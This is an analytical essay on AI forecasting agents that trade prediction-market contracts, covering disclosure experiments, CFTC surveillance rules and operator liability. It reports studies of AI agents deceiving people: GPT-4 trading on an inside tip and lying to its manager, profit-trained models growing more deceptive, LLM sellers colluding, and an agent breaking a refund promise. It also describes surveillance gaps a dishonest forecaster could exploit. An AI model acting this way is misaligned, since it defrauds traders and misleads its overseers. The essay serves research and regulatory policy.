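The newsroom bans are the simplest rules to follow, and readers don't have to calculate anything. But they work because a reporter's salary doesn't depend on trading. Under such a ban, a forecasting company that pays for its research with trading profits would have to give up either publishing or trading.

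### Does disclosure work?

The best-known evidence against relying on disclosure is Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, some participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other participants who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. When advisers earned more from high estimates, the researchers told some estimators about this incentive but not others.

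| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers with a hidden incentive to exaggerate gave advice $3.68 higher than advisers paid for accuracy. When estimators knew about the incentive, the gap was $7.68. These estimators ignored about half of that gap, compared with 29% for estimators who didn't know, but their estimates were still higher than those of estimators who didn't know because their advisers exaggerated so much more.

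*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examines the reasons. Advisers who expected people to discount their advice exaggerated more to make up for it. Some also seemed to feel that disclosure made exaggeration fair, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. People came closer to discounting biased advice enough when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. A prediction site could similarly place a trader's forecast next to one from a forecaster who doesn't trade.

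Other experiments suggest that disclosure doesn't always backfire. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were about as common with disclosure as without it, and that advisers didn't consider lying more acceptable after disclosing. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when investors could also impose sanctions on advisers. A subscription business, where readers can leave, seems closer to that setting than to a single anonymous encounter over a jar of coins.

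Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, more of them avoided it if they had to disclose it. In earlier experiments, the researchers had assigned the conflict, so advisers couldn't avoid it. An operator can avoid it by not trading the contracts it forecasts. A disclosure rule might therefore help largely by leading some operators to stop trading those contracts, even if readers still discount the other operators' forecasts too little.

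Skepticism should help more in prediction markets than it did in these experiments. An estimator who was properly skeptical of the advice could improve only their own answer, but skeptical traders can correct the price for everyone, at least in a busy market. People who read the forecast without looking at the price don't benefit from that correction.

The two explanations for the backfire also apply differently to AI. There is little reason to expect a disclosure notice to make a forecasting program feel entitled to exaggerate, though its operator might. But an agent trained on trading profits could learn to compensate for skeptical readers, because larger exaggerations would earn more once readers had begun to discount its forecasts.

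### Forecasts of an election or a game

Suppose an operator holds 10,000 YES contracts on a Senate race and publishes its agent's forecast on a free website without mentioning the position. The agent estimates 50%, but the site shows 62.5%. The operator has misstated its opinion, and under Omnicare, a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold that opinion. If the contract is a swap, the CFTC could use Rule 180.1, and the agent's saved estimate would be useful evidence. It could also use the rule if the operator published an honest 50% but claimed to have no stake in the race, or said it was holding until election day while preparing to sell.

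Now suppose the site publishes its honest 50% forecast but doesn't disclose the operator's trading. The price rises from 40 cents to 45 and the operator sells. An adviser who did this with shares would have to disclose it under Capital Gains, and in the EU it could be manipulation if the contract were a covered instrument. For an event contract in the US, the operator probably has no duty to disclose if readers pay nothing and its silence doesn't make any of its statements misleading. Paying subscribers have a stronger claim under Section 4o, but they would be asking a court to extend the reasoning in Capital Gains from a trusted adviser to a seller of standardized probabilities.

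Which disclosure rules apply also depends on the subject of the contract. The SEC's antifraud rules may cover a contract on a company's share price. Contracts on interest rates or elections are more likely to count as swaps than contracts on regular-season football games. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that more than a dozen states have challenged the CFTC's authority over prediction markets and that Minnesota has banned them. If courts decide that sports contracts aren't swaps, neither the trading-advisor rules nor Rule 180.1 would normally apply to forecasts of them. Customers would have to rely on wire-fraud prosecutions, state consumer-protection and gambling laws, and the exchange's own rules. Newsroom codes don't bind AI companies, and ProPublica's allows most of its staff to bet on sports. Sports contracts account for most of the money traded, so for most of the market it remains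 uncertain whether an AI forecaster has to disclose anything.

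## What exchanges and regulators can see

If an operator doesn't have to disclose its position, readers depend on the exchange and the CFTC to notice when the operator publishes a misleading forecast. Suppose a forecasting company carries out the rate-cut scheme described earlier. It buys 10,000 YES contracts on Monday, publishes 62.5% instead of its agent's actual estimate of 50% at noon on Tuesday, and sells everything ten minutes later. The exchange has an exact record of both trades, but that record doesn't include the forecast.

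### Opening the account

An exchange's rulebook and the CFTC order that licensed it determine who may trade there, according to Dechert. Some of the newer exchanges let ordinary customers trade directly, without the broker they would need to buy shares, so the exchange has to check these customers' identities itself.

The CFTC can't yet count on receiving what an exchange learns about its traders. Under the existing requirement, quoted in Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*, a designated contract market (DCM) must supply data identifying traders only "if the [DCM] maintains such data". This gap mattered less when most trading went through brokers, which themselves had to report large traders.

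Breen reports that a few weeks before the CFTC proposed closing the gap in mid-2026, Kalshi announced employment checks of customers in selected markets where confidential information is especially valuable. The checks are meant to catch insiders, so they probably wouldn't stop the forecasting company, which has no connection to the Federal Reserve and no confidential information about the rate decision.

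### What the exchange must do

The Commodity Exchange Act sets 23 "core principles" for designated contract markets. Core Principle 3, the ban on easily manipulated contracts, applies before trading starts. Core Principle 4 requires the exchange to monitor trading as it happens and to be able to reconstruct it afterwards. Core Principles 2 and 13 require the exchange to enforce its own rules and have procedures to discipline, suspend or expel traders. In a March 2026 advisory, CFTC staff reminded exchanges of their duties, according to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*.

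CFTC regulations also require an exchange's automated surveillance system to process each day's orders and trades within 24 hours of the end of the trading day. The exchange's audit trail must connect orders to accounts and let investigators replay the order book, including cancelled orders. Once the exchange opens an investigation, it normally has a year to finish.

In the rate-cut example, the system would record Monday's purchase, Tuesday's jump in price and the sale that followed. It might produce an alert if the account had done an unusually large share of the day's trading. But successful traders routinely buy low and sell high, and the audit trail looks the same whether the seller caused the rise or was lucky. The best evidence of deception is on the company's website and in its agent's logs.

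### How Kalshi caught its first offenders

The CFTC publicized two of Kalshi's disciplinary cases in its February 2026 enforcement advisory. In one, Kalshi fined a political candidate $2,246.36. The candidate had bet about $200 on their own candidacy in May 2025 and then posted a video online showing the trade.

The other concerned a video editor for a popular YouTube channel, who bet about $4,000 on contracts about the channel in August and September 2025. The editor won nearly every time, often on long shots, which triggered an alert in Kalshi's surveillance system. Other users had also reported the trades. Kalshi took back $5,397.58 in profits, added a $15,000 penalty and suspended the editor for two years.

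In both cases Kalshi needed information from outside the order book. The candidate supplied it by posting the video, and the editor's winning streak looked like insider trading only once Kalshi knew where the editor worked.

Comparing when the account trades with when the company publishes its forecasts would be a better way to catch a dishonest forecaster than looking for a winning streak, because an honest agent with excellent forecasts would have a winning streak too. Kalshi could compare these times for a few well-known forecasters by reading their websites, but no rule requires forecasters to send the exchange what they publish.

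These cases also involved small customers. An exchange earns fees on each trade, so banning one of its busiest accounts would cost it far more than banning a candidate who bet $200. Kalshi later referred Santos and Perez to the CFTC, which shows that it will act against well-connected people, but neither was an important source of revenue.

### What exchanges must report from 2027

On November 23, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on event-contract data and a technical guidebook for exchanges (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Data Reporting for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Most event contracts had technically been subject to swap reporting rules, which suit large private deals between banks better than $50 bets. Since 2017, CFTC staff had issued 16 no-action letters agreeing not to enforce those rules if exchanges reported in other ways. Chairman Michael Selig called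 such letters "band-aids for unworkable regulations".

The new section 16.03 replaces the letters with permanent duties. It covers "fully collateralized" contracts, for which each trader pays upfront the most they could lose. The fullest account of the requirements is in an investment newsletter, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026).

| What the exchange must provide | Who gets it | Parts of section 16.03 | Compliance date |
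|---|---|---|---|
| Time, contract, quantity and price of each trade, as soon as technologically practicable | The public | (a), (b)(2), (b)(3) and (f), shared with the row below | January 29, 2027 |
| Each contract's outcome and the data source that settled it, by noon Eastern time on the next business day | The CFTC | (b)(2) | January 29, 2027 |
| Reports on large positions | The CFTC | (b)(1), (c), (d) and (e) | July 26, 2027 |
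| Daily account files, by 9 a.m., with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer, and anyone who guarantees the account or holds a financial interest of at least 10% | The CFTC | (g) | About November 30, 2027 |

The January date comes from *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The first deadline falls 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which implies publication on November 30, 2026. The identity requirement takes effect 12 months after publication, whereas the CFTC's July proposal would have given exchanges only 60 days to start collecting identities. For most of 2027, the CFTC will therefore receive better data on trades without a guarantee that it can identify who made them.

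The public trade data could help outsiders spot scalping. In the example, anyone could see that traders sold at least 10,000 contracts soon after noon on Tuesday. If heavy selling followed one company's optimistic forecasts week after week, a journalist might investigate. But the data don't identify the seller, and an unrelated trader who already owned the contracts might also take the opportunity to sell. The July proposal required exchanges to keep the data online for at least a year, which would be long enough to look for a pattern.

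Once the CFTC has both the settlement reports and the account files, it could search them for people who break Kalshi's rule against trading contracts that their employer settles. The same search could find a forecasting company that trades contracts that settle on its own published probabilities.

The 10% rule helps when a forecasting company trades through a subsidiary, because the account file should name the parent. But if eleven backers own equal shares of the trading company, each has about 9.1% and the file needn't name any of them. The exchange relies on customers to report their own occupation and employer, so someone hiding a connection to a forecasting company could write "self-employed".

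### Positions too small to report

The CFTC has long required routine reports on large traders. According to Seward & Kissel, the July proposal set the threshold for event contracts at 125,000 contracts, or $125,000 in notional value, to exclude nearly all retail traders. The company in the example could hold twelve times as many contracts as it does without appearing in these reports. Santos's 23,000 NO contracts would also have been far below the threshold.

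The large-trader threshold is high relative to trading in the markets that are easiest to manipulate. In the Asterisk sample, the median market on wars, epidemics and similar risks had $82,000 in total trading. If that figure counts each contract at its $1 payout, one account could do all the trading in such a market without qualifying as a large trader.

Under an older rule, section 16.02, exchanges send the CFTC daily data on individual trades, including small ones, and the related orders. The identity requirement should eventually make it possible to add up one owner's trades. Staff have to search these records to find the accounts that matter, whereas the large-trader reports identify them directly.

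Trades through brokers may be harder to follow. Where customers don't all deal directly with the exchange, brokers have to report positions and who owns and controls the accounts. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, warned in its comment letter *Data Reporting Requirements for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) that brokers might be unable to do this. Their systems may not be able to identify event contracts, and if a contract is reported as a future, the systems may also treat it as one for every other purpose, such as margin and the protection of customers' money. FIA wanted the CFTC to adapt the swap-reporting rules instead. Brokers have an interest in avoiding new costs, but the technical problem is plausible, and it would affect agents that trade through a brokerage app.

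### Which contracts the rules cover

The CFTC approved another rule on December 4, 2026, which amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an Appendix F (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). Regulation 40.11 used to ban outright any contract involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The June proposal for the rule would replace the ban with a review of whether each such contract is contrary to the public interest, according to Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026).

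The CFTC's proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists factors for this review that include how much useful information the contract's price provides, how easily someone could manipulate it, and whether the exchange can police it. The proposal favors sports contracts on aggregate results, such as final scores, over ones that depend on one player's actions or on pure chance. That would remove some contracts that a single person can control, but it would do little about a contract on what a chatbot will say, because chatbots are not on the list of activities. The exchange would still have to satisfy Core Principle 3.

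The CFTC is also trying to settle which contracts it regulates. Its October proposal on the definition of "swap" would codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, and affirm its view that states can't regulate them (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). The agency argues that Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction over derivatives exchanges in 1974 because differing state rules had damaged national markets. In *KalshiEX v. Flaherty* (2026), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia described the law's purpose in similar terms. Gayed reports that the CFTC is suing three states to defend this position.

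States that object treat many of these contracts as gambling, which states have traditionally regulated. A federal judge in Michigan gave them some support by holding that Polymarket's contracts weren't swaps. A CFTC rule can't settle the dispute by itself, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright requires courts to interpret statutes without deferring to the agencies that administer them.

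The dispute affects surveillance because section 16.03 generally covers event contracts that are swaps. If courts decide that sports contracts are not swaps, the CFTC could lose its clear right to data on about 90% of Kalshi's volume. Exchanges might be able to redesign some contracts as futures, which have their own reporting rules, but a state that treated the original contracts as gambling would probably challenge the redesigned ones too.

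### What the records leave out

None of the new fields shows whether a person or a model chose the trade. The CFTC's ownership and control reports list the account's controller, which CFTC regulations define as a natural person who directs the trading. If an AI agent runs the account, the report would list someone at the company, who might not have known about the trade until after it was made.

The records also don't identify the model. Suppose 500 customers of a brokerage app use the same company's agent, and it sells the same contract for all of them within a second. The account files would show 500 people with different jobs and addresses. An investigator might suspect a conspiracy, or might miss the connection because each trade was small. The company that built the agent owns none of the accounts, so its name wouldn't appear in the files, and nothing in them would link the trades to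 a forecast it had published just before the sale.

The most important omission is what the operator published that day. Santos and Left posted their statements on X, where the time of each post was public and they could not change it. A forecasting company usually publishes on its own website, where it can overwrite an old number with a new one. By the time an exchange finishes an investigation a year later, Tuesday's 62.5% forecast may no longer be on the site. Forecasts sent only to paying subscribers may never have been public.

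An investigator can ask the operator for its records, and the CFTC can subpoena them. Exchanges must require their traders to keep records of their trading, including in related markets, but that duty doesn't clearly extend to an agent's prompts, saved estimates or drafts. The forecaster may also be exempt from the CFTC's record-keeping rules for advisors. If the company kept only the published forecast of 62.5% and discarded the agent's original estimate of 50%, the investigator would have trouble showing that the forecast was dishonest.

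### Rules that identify automated orders

Other markets already record some of this information. The European Union's MiFID II rules require trading venues to make their members flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm behind each one. Investment firms' reports to regulators have separate fields for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm that carried it out. The firm must give each algorithm its own identifier and use it consistently, so a regulator can follow one algorithm across many trades.

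These fields would be less informative for many AI agents because they identify people and algorithms inside the investment firm. If a customer runs an agent and sends its orders through a broker, the agent makes its decisions outside the firm, so the broker's report wouldn't identify the agent's model.

It is also unclear what counts as one algorithm. The EU designation applies to a set of code or a trading strategy. Raven-Agent's operator could replace the agent's language model, leave the separate trading code alone, and argue that the algorithm was the same, even though the new model might produce completely different forecasts.

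CME Group uses a simpler system, in which every electronic order on its main trading platform carries a manual or automated flag and an identifier for the person or team responsible. An order from an agent on the Public app would presumably count as automated, because the customer approves the rules in advance rather than each trade. If a customer types in an order that an AI recommended, it counts as manual.

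A manual-or-automated flag on event contracts would be easy to add because an exchange can already see whether an order came from its app or through the interface it provides for programs. The flag would help investigators distinguish a person's impulsive bet from a program that does the same thing after every forecast. But it would also mark orders from automated market makers, which do a great deal of ordinary trading, so it would narrow the search only a little. An identifier for the model would be more useful for finding the 500 customers whose agents all sold at once.

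### Blockchain venues

Section 16.03 applies only to registered exchanges, so Polymarket's older venue doesn't have to file any of these reports. But anyone can look up every completed trade by every wallet there, which is how the Columbia researchers and Compound AI found suspicious wallets. Researchers can't do the same on Kalshi without the company's cooperation.

| Information | Registered exchange, under the new rule | Polymarket's blockchain venue |
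|---|---|---|
| Time, size and price of trades | Public | Public |
| All trades by one account | Exchange and CFTC | Public, by wallet |
| The owner's name and employer | Exchange and CFTC | Often unknown |
| Cancelled orders, by account | Exchange, and the CFTC on request | Polymarket |
| Forecasts the owner published | Not in the records | Not in the records |

Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and puts only completed trades on the blockchain, so cancelled orders are missing from the public record. This makes it much easier for outsiders to look for wash trading than for spoofing, because the main evidence of spoofing is orders that never became trades.

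An honest operator can use a blockchain to prove what it did. Anyone who reads one of Raven-Agent's forecasts can check the agent's public profile to see whether it bought, sold or did nothing. Kalshi customers can't offer the same proof just by naming an account. But a public wallet shows only its own trades, and the operator could take the opposite position from a second wallet. Transfers between wallets sometimes reveal a common owner, as they did in the Columbia study, but an operator could avoid this by funding each wallet separately.

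Investigators can still trace some wallets to their owners, because many people buy their cryptocurrency from companies that verify customers' identities, and US authorities can demand those companies' records. The Van Dyke case shows that prosecutors can charge a named person over trades on an offshore venue. Tracing works best when investigators already have a reason to look at a particular wallet. It's much less practical for checking thousands of agents, especially if their operators live abroad.

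Exchanges and regulators could also miss a scheme that uses both kinds of venue. A company could publish a forecast about a contract on Kalshi, where it has no position, and profit from the matching contract on a blockchain, where traders quickly copy the change in price. Kalshi's audit trail would show no trade by the company, because the trade would be on the blockchain, recorded without the company's name.

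### Surveillance by software

The amount of trading already makes manual review impractical. Volume on registered prediction exchanges exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC, and monthly volume is now several times that. In August 2025 the CFTC announced that it would replace its 1990s surveillance software with a Nasdaq system that generates automatic alerts and analyzes trading across markets.

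AI could read what traders publish, which these systems don't do. A language model could collect forecasts from public websites, record when each one appeared, and look for accounts that traded shortly before and after. This would have been extremely tedious for human staff but is easy for current models. However, even an accurate program would produce mostly false alarms if it searched every account.

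Suppose an exchange has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to people who scalp their own forecasts. A program catches 90% of the scalpers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 90 scalpers and about 1,000 honest traders, so investigators would have to check about twelve flagged accounts to find one scalper.

Now suppose the employer field narrows the search to 1,000 accounts whose owners work for companies that publish forecasts, and half of the scalpers are among them. The same program would flag 45 scalpers and about one honest trader. It would miss the 50 scalpers who had used a friend's account or given a false employer, but nearly every alert would be worth investigating. The CFTC can't count on having that field for every trader until about the end of November 2027.

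## Who is liable when the agent decides

Investigators can use an alert to identify which account sold contracts after a misleading forecast. To win most cases, they also have to prove what somebody intended or knew. That is fairly straightforward if a person wrote the forecast and placed the order, but if an AI agent did both, the operator can say that nobody at the company decided to mislead anyone.

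The AI agent can't be the defendant, because the Commodity Exchange Act applies to people, companies and other legal entities. The Act also makes a company responsible for what people do on its behalf at work, which is how the CFTC held Coinbase liable for its employee's wash trades. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, says that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not agents in the legal sense. The law can treat the intent of an employee who misleads the market as the company's, but when a program misleads the market, there may be no human intent to attribute.

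### Intent, recklessness and supervision

Traditional price manipulation is the hardest charge to prove. The CFTC has to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price became artificial (it no longer reflected genuine supply and demand), that the accused caused this, and that they intended it. For attempted manipulation, the agency doesn't have to show that the price became artificial, but it still has to show intent.

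In CFTC v. Wilson (2018), the agency accused the trading firm DRW of placing bids to raise the settlement price of interest-rate contracts it already owned. A federal judge in New York ruled for DRW after a trial, finding that the firm honestly believed the contracts were worth at least what it bid. An operator whose agent buys contracts because its forecast is above the market price would have a similar defense, even if the purchases moved the price substantially.

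Rule 180.1 requires deception, but the deception can be reckless rather than intentional. Conduct is reckless when it falls so far short of ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person didn't know what they were doing. Carelessness alone doesn't qualify. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness isn't enough for spoofing, because the trader must intend to cancel the order.

Two other rules are easier to break. Rule 166.3 requires firms registered with the CFTC to supervise their business diligently. The agency can enforce it without proving that anyone meant harm or that poor supervision led to another violation. But the rule doesn't cover a forecasting company that trades only its own money and doesn't have to register. Section 4o bans advisors from defrauding their clients. In Messer v. E.F. Hutton (1988), a federal appeals court held that one part of the section doesn't require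 intent. Paying subscribers might therefore have a claim against a careless forecaster that readers of a free website would not.

### Three operators

Suppose three operators each run an agent that owns 10,000 YES contracts on a rate cut, bought at 40 cents. Each agent estimates the chance of a cut at 40%, publishes a forecast of 52.5%, and sells its contracts at 46.25 cents. By each agent's own estimate, its buyers have overpaid by $625, which is also its operator's profit.

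| What the operator did | Traditional manipulation | Rule 180.1 | Failure to supervise, if registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to mislead readers | Probably liable | Liable | Liable |
| Rewarded profit and ignored warning signs | Probably not liable | Liable if the signs were clear enough | Liable |
| Took reasonable care | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The first operator told the agent to get the price up before selling. Using a program doesn't shield this operator from liability, and the written instruction is strong evidence against them. In United States v. Coscia (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a trader whose programs placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

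The second operator trained its agent on trading profits and gave it no instructions about misleading anyone. An employee then compared the agent's saved estimates with its published forecasts. On each of the last 20 contracts the agent owned, the published forecast was higher than the saved estimate. If the gaps were equally likely to go either way, that would happen about once in a million times. The employee reported the pattern, but the operator changed nothing. Continuing to publish after such a warning is probably reckless, but recklessness would be harder to show for the forecasts published before it.

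An operator that never saves its agent's estimates won't get this warning, so a recklessness standard gives companies a reason not to save them. The Supreme Court's ruling in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, offers a partial answer. The Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. But this doesn't cover an operator that kept poor records and had no suspicions.

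The third operator tested its agent before launch and compared the two numbers every day. When a gap appeared, it stopped the agent and corrected the forecast. It has probably broken none of these rules, but the buyers have still lost $625. Without a violation, the CFTC has no clear basis to make the operator return the money.

### Proposals for self-learning programs

In *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?*, a 2015 law review article, Gregory Scopino considers what happens when a program discovers by itself a strategy that would be illegal for a person. Laws that require intent may not apply to anyone, so he looks to rules that don't require it, especially the duty to supervise. The main objection is that this duty covers only registered firms. Regulators would also have to say what good supervision of a learning program involves, or firms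 would find out only after something had gone wrong.

Gina-Gail Fletcher goes further in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021). She argues that an algorithm can't form intent, and that the intent of the people behind it is nearly impossible to prove except in egregious cases, so punishment is too uncertain to deter anyone. She proposes that liability should depend more on harm to the market and less on the trader's state of mind. Under such a rule, the third operator might have to repay the $625.

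The objection to Fletcher's approach is that honest trades also move prices, sometimes at other people's expense, as DRW's bids did to the traders on the other side. A court would also have to estimate what the price would have been without the agent's forecast or trade. Rasooly and Rozzi could measure this only because they had chosen at random which markets to disturb. The approach works better for false forecasts than for large trades, because the agent's saved estimate shows what an honest forecast would have been.

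In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue that opaque programs undermine tests of causation as well as intent. An investigator may be unable to show which human decision led to the harmful trade. In a later paper, they propose regulating AI trading systems at every stage, from design and testing to use. This would help prevent harm as well as assign blame afterwards. But it would be expensive for small operators, and testing before launch may miss what an agent learns later.

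These proposals predate the wide use of language models as trading agents, and language models can leave more evidence than earlier programs. The AI traders in Galanis's experiment, for example, wrote private notes as well as public comments. Such notes might show that an agent planned to mislead readers, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision. The notes wouldn't show that the operator knew about the plan unless the operator had read them.

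### Do agents mislead people without being told to?

How much the gap matters depends on how often agents do this unprompted. A trading program can learn illegal strategies just by maximizing profit. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd trained a detector to recognize spoofing, using a program written to spoof in a simulated stock market. He then replaced that program with one that was rewarded only for profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself. When Byrd used the detector to change its rewards, the new program stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it made less than it could have by spoofing. If the same approach works in real markets, it is reasonable to expect operators to use it.

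The best-known experiment with a language model dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a company under pressure to improve its results. The model received an inside tip about a merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs, it traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

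*Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, shows that training models to compete for an audience can make them less honest. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Deception rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful, so an operator that trains its agent on profit can't assume that an instruction to be honest will keep it honest. However, these were small models, and other language models played the audience.

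Other experiments have looked at price-fixing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, also from 2025, tested language models as sellers in a simulated market. They colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending-machine business, had agreed on prices with its rivals and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. But its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, so this wasn't entirely unprompted.

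The closest evidence for prediction markets is mixed. Galanis's AI traders posted many misleading comments, while Tran and Yu's untrained language models showed no sign of colluding in a trading market. Neither experiment tested an agent that publishes forecasts for outside readers while holding contracts, and no other experiment seems to have measured how often such an agent exaggerates. Most of the models in these experiments are much less capable than the best current ones.

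After these experiments, an operator can no longer plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen that an agent trained on profit would mislead people. This helps show that an operator who didn't check was careless. It is weaker evidence of recklessness, because general research doesn't show what the operator knew about its own agent.

### Duties on automated trading

Regulation AT, which the CFTC proposed in 2015 and revised in 2016, would have closed part of the gap in supervision. It would have required some automated trading firms to register even if they held no customer money, follow detailed risk controls, and give the agency their source code without a subpoena.

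Exchanges and trading firms objected strongly to the proposal. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records that all 19 letters it received after a public roundtable expressed concern. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2020 by a 3–2 vote. It specifically rejected registering new classes of traders and demanding source code without a subpoena. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal wrongly assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and that it would have locked in a list of controls from 2015.

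Source code would also reveal less about today's agents. An investigator could read Raven-Agent's fixed trading code and see how it sizes a bet. But its probabilities come from a language model, and the code wouldn't show whether the model exaggerates when the agent owns the contract. Saved prompts, estimates and forecasts would be more useful.

The CFTC set out a more flexible approach in its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it can trade, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020) describes these requirements as applying directly to exchanges and only indirectly to traders. Berkovitz had voted against withdrawing Regulation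 AT but supported the principles as "an incremental step".

The principles address malfunctions rather than dishonesty. The CFTC describes a market disruption as an event that materially interferes with the exchange's operation or with other people's ability to trade. A faulty program that floods an exchange with messages could cause one, as could a program that pushes prices so far from prevailing levels that the exchange has to cancel many trades. An agent that publishes 52.5% and sells 10,000 contracts wouldn't normally cause a disruption, because the exchange keeps working and everyone can still trade.

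Critics such as the advocacy group Better Markets said that the principles were too vague and that exchanges' incentives differ from the public's. The CFTC replied that it can enforce broad principles, and pointed to its 2015 case against TeraExchange, a swap trading platform that had failed to enforce bans on wash trading and prearranged trades. The case is a useful precedent for punishing an exchange that tolerates misconduct, but it doesn't make an agent's operator liable.

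In December 2024, four divisions of the CFTC (2024) issued a staff advisory on AI. Its definition of AI covers both systems that make predictions and systems that make decisions. The staff reminded exchanges, brokers, registered trading advisors and other regulated firms that their existing duties apply whatever technology they use, even if they buy it from another company. A registered advisor therefore can't excuse a false disclosure by saying that a model wrote it.

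The advisory creates no new binding rules and represents only the staff's views. The staff addressed it to registered firms and exchanges, so, like Rule 166.3, it leaves out a company that publishes forecasts under the exemption for standardized advice and trades with its own money.

### The October 2026 forum

In September 2026, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public discussions on financial technology, beginning on October 28 with AI and "agentic finance", in which AI agents act for people. One of the day's two panels was about whether and how the agency's rules should apply to agents' transactions. The agenda proposed no new rules, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

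CFTC Chairman Michael Selig asked who must register, who is liable and on whose behalf an agent trades. His example was a refrigerator that stakes Ether, locking up the cryptocurrency to earn rewards (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026).

Current law is reasonably clear on these questions when a forecasting company runs its own agent and trades with its own money. The company usually doesn't have to register for that trading, and it is liable for deception that it intended or recklessly allowed. The law is less clear when one company builds an agent and other people use it.

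Suppose a developer owns YES contracts and its agent buys the same contracts for 500 customers, pushing up the price just before the developer sells. The customers probably don't know this is happening. If the agent has general permission to trade for them, the developer doesn't qualify for the exemption for standardized advice and may have to register as a trading advisor, which would give it a duty to supervise. The developer could also be liable for fraud if it designed the agent to do this, even though the orders came from the customers' accounts.

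A developer that sells software and has no position of its own is harder to hold responsible for what a customer does with the software. Liability for aiding someone else's violation generally requires knowing about the wrongdoing and meaning to help. In 2019, US prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written a trading program for the British spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A developer who sold a general-purpose model without knowing what the customer was trading would probably be even harder to convict.

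Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach that considers the risks and asked the industry for feedback. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has also indicated the agency may write rules for AI used in trading and financial advice. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have proposed any rule on who is liable for an agent's trades. It proposed new protections for retail traders on December 3, but Newsroom America's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment on Rule Amendments to Strengthen Retail Trader Protections* (2026) describes these as a response to the growth in retail trading, not to the questions Selig raised about agents.

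## Proposals for restricting AI agents that publish and trade

Most of the options for restricting these agents come from rules for people. The proposals written with AI in mind would mainly have operators identify themselves, report on their systems and keep records. Investigating a misleading forecast means proving what somebody knew or intended. Restrictions on trading, such as a cap on positions, are easier to enforce because a breach shows up in account records.

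The pricing model allows these options to be compared by their effect on an agent's gain from lying, which is (*x*λ)²/(4*k*), where *x* is the agent's position, λ is the market's response, and *k* is the cost of misreporting. A restriction can reduce the gain by lowering *x* or λ, or by raising *k*. In the worked examples, an agent trading 10,000 contracts gains $312.50 by lying, whether it publishes between buying and selling or before buying.

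### Banning one of the two roles

The simplest rule would forbid operators from trading on events that their agents publicly forecast. This would reduce *x* to zero and remove the gain in both sequences, as long as the ban also covers trades after publication.

The idea comes from human markets, where newsrooms such as ProPublica already forbid their staff to bet on news. The crypto news site Parameter reports that Kalshi similarly bars staff of news organizations' decision desks, who announce the projected winners of elections, from trading on Senate races. The ban also covers Senate staff, employees of political action committees and people who count votes.

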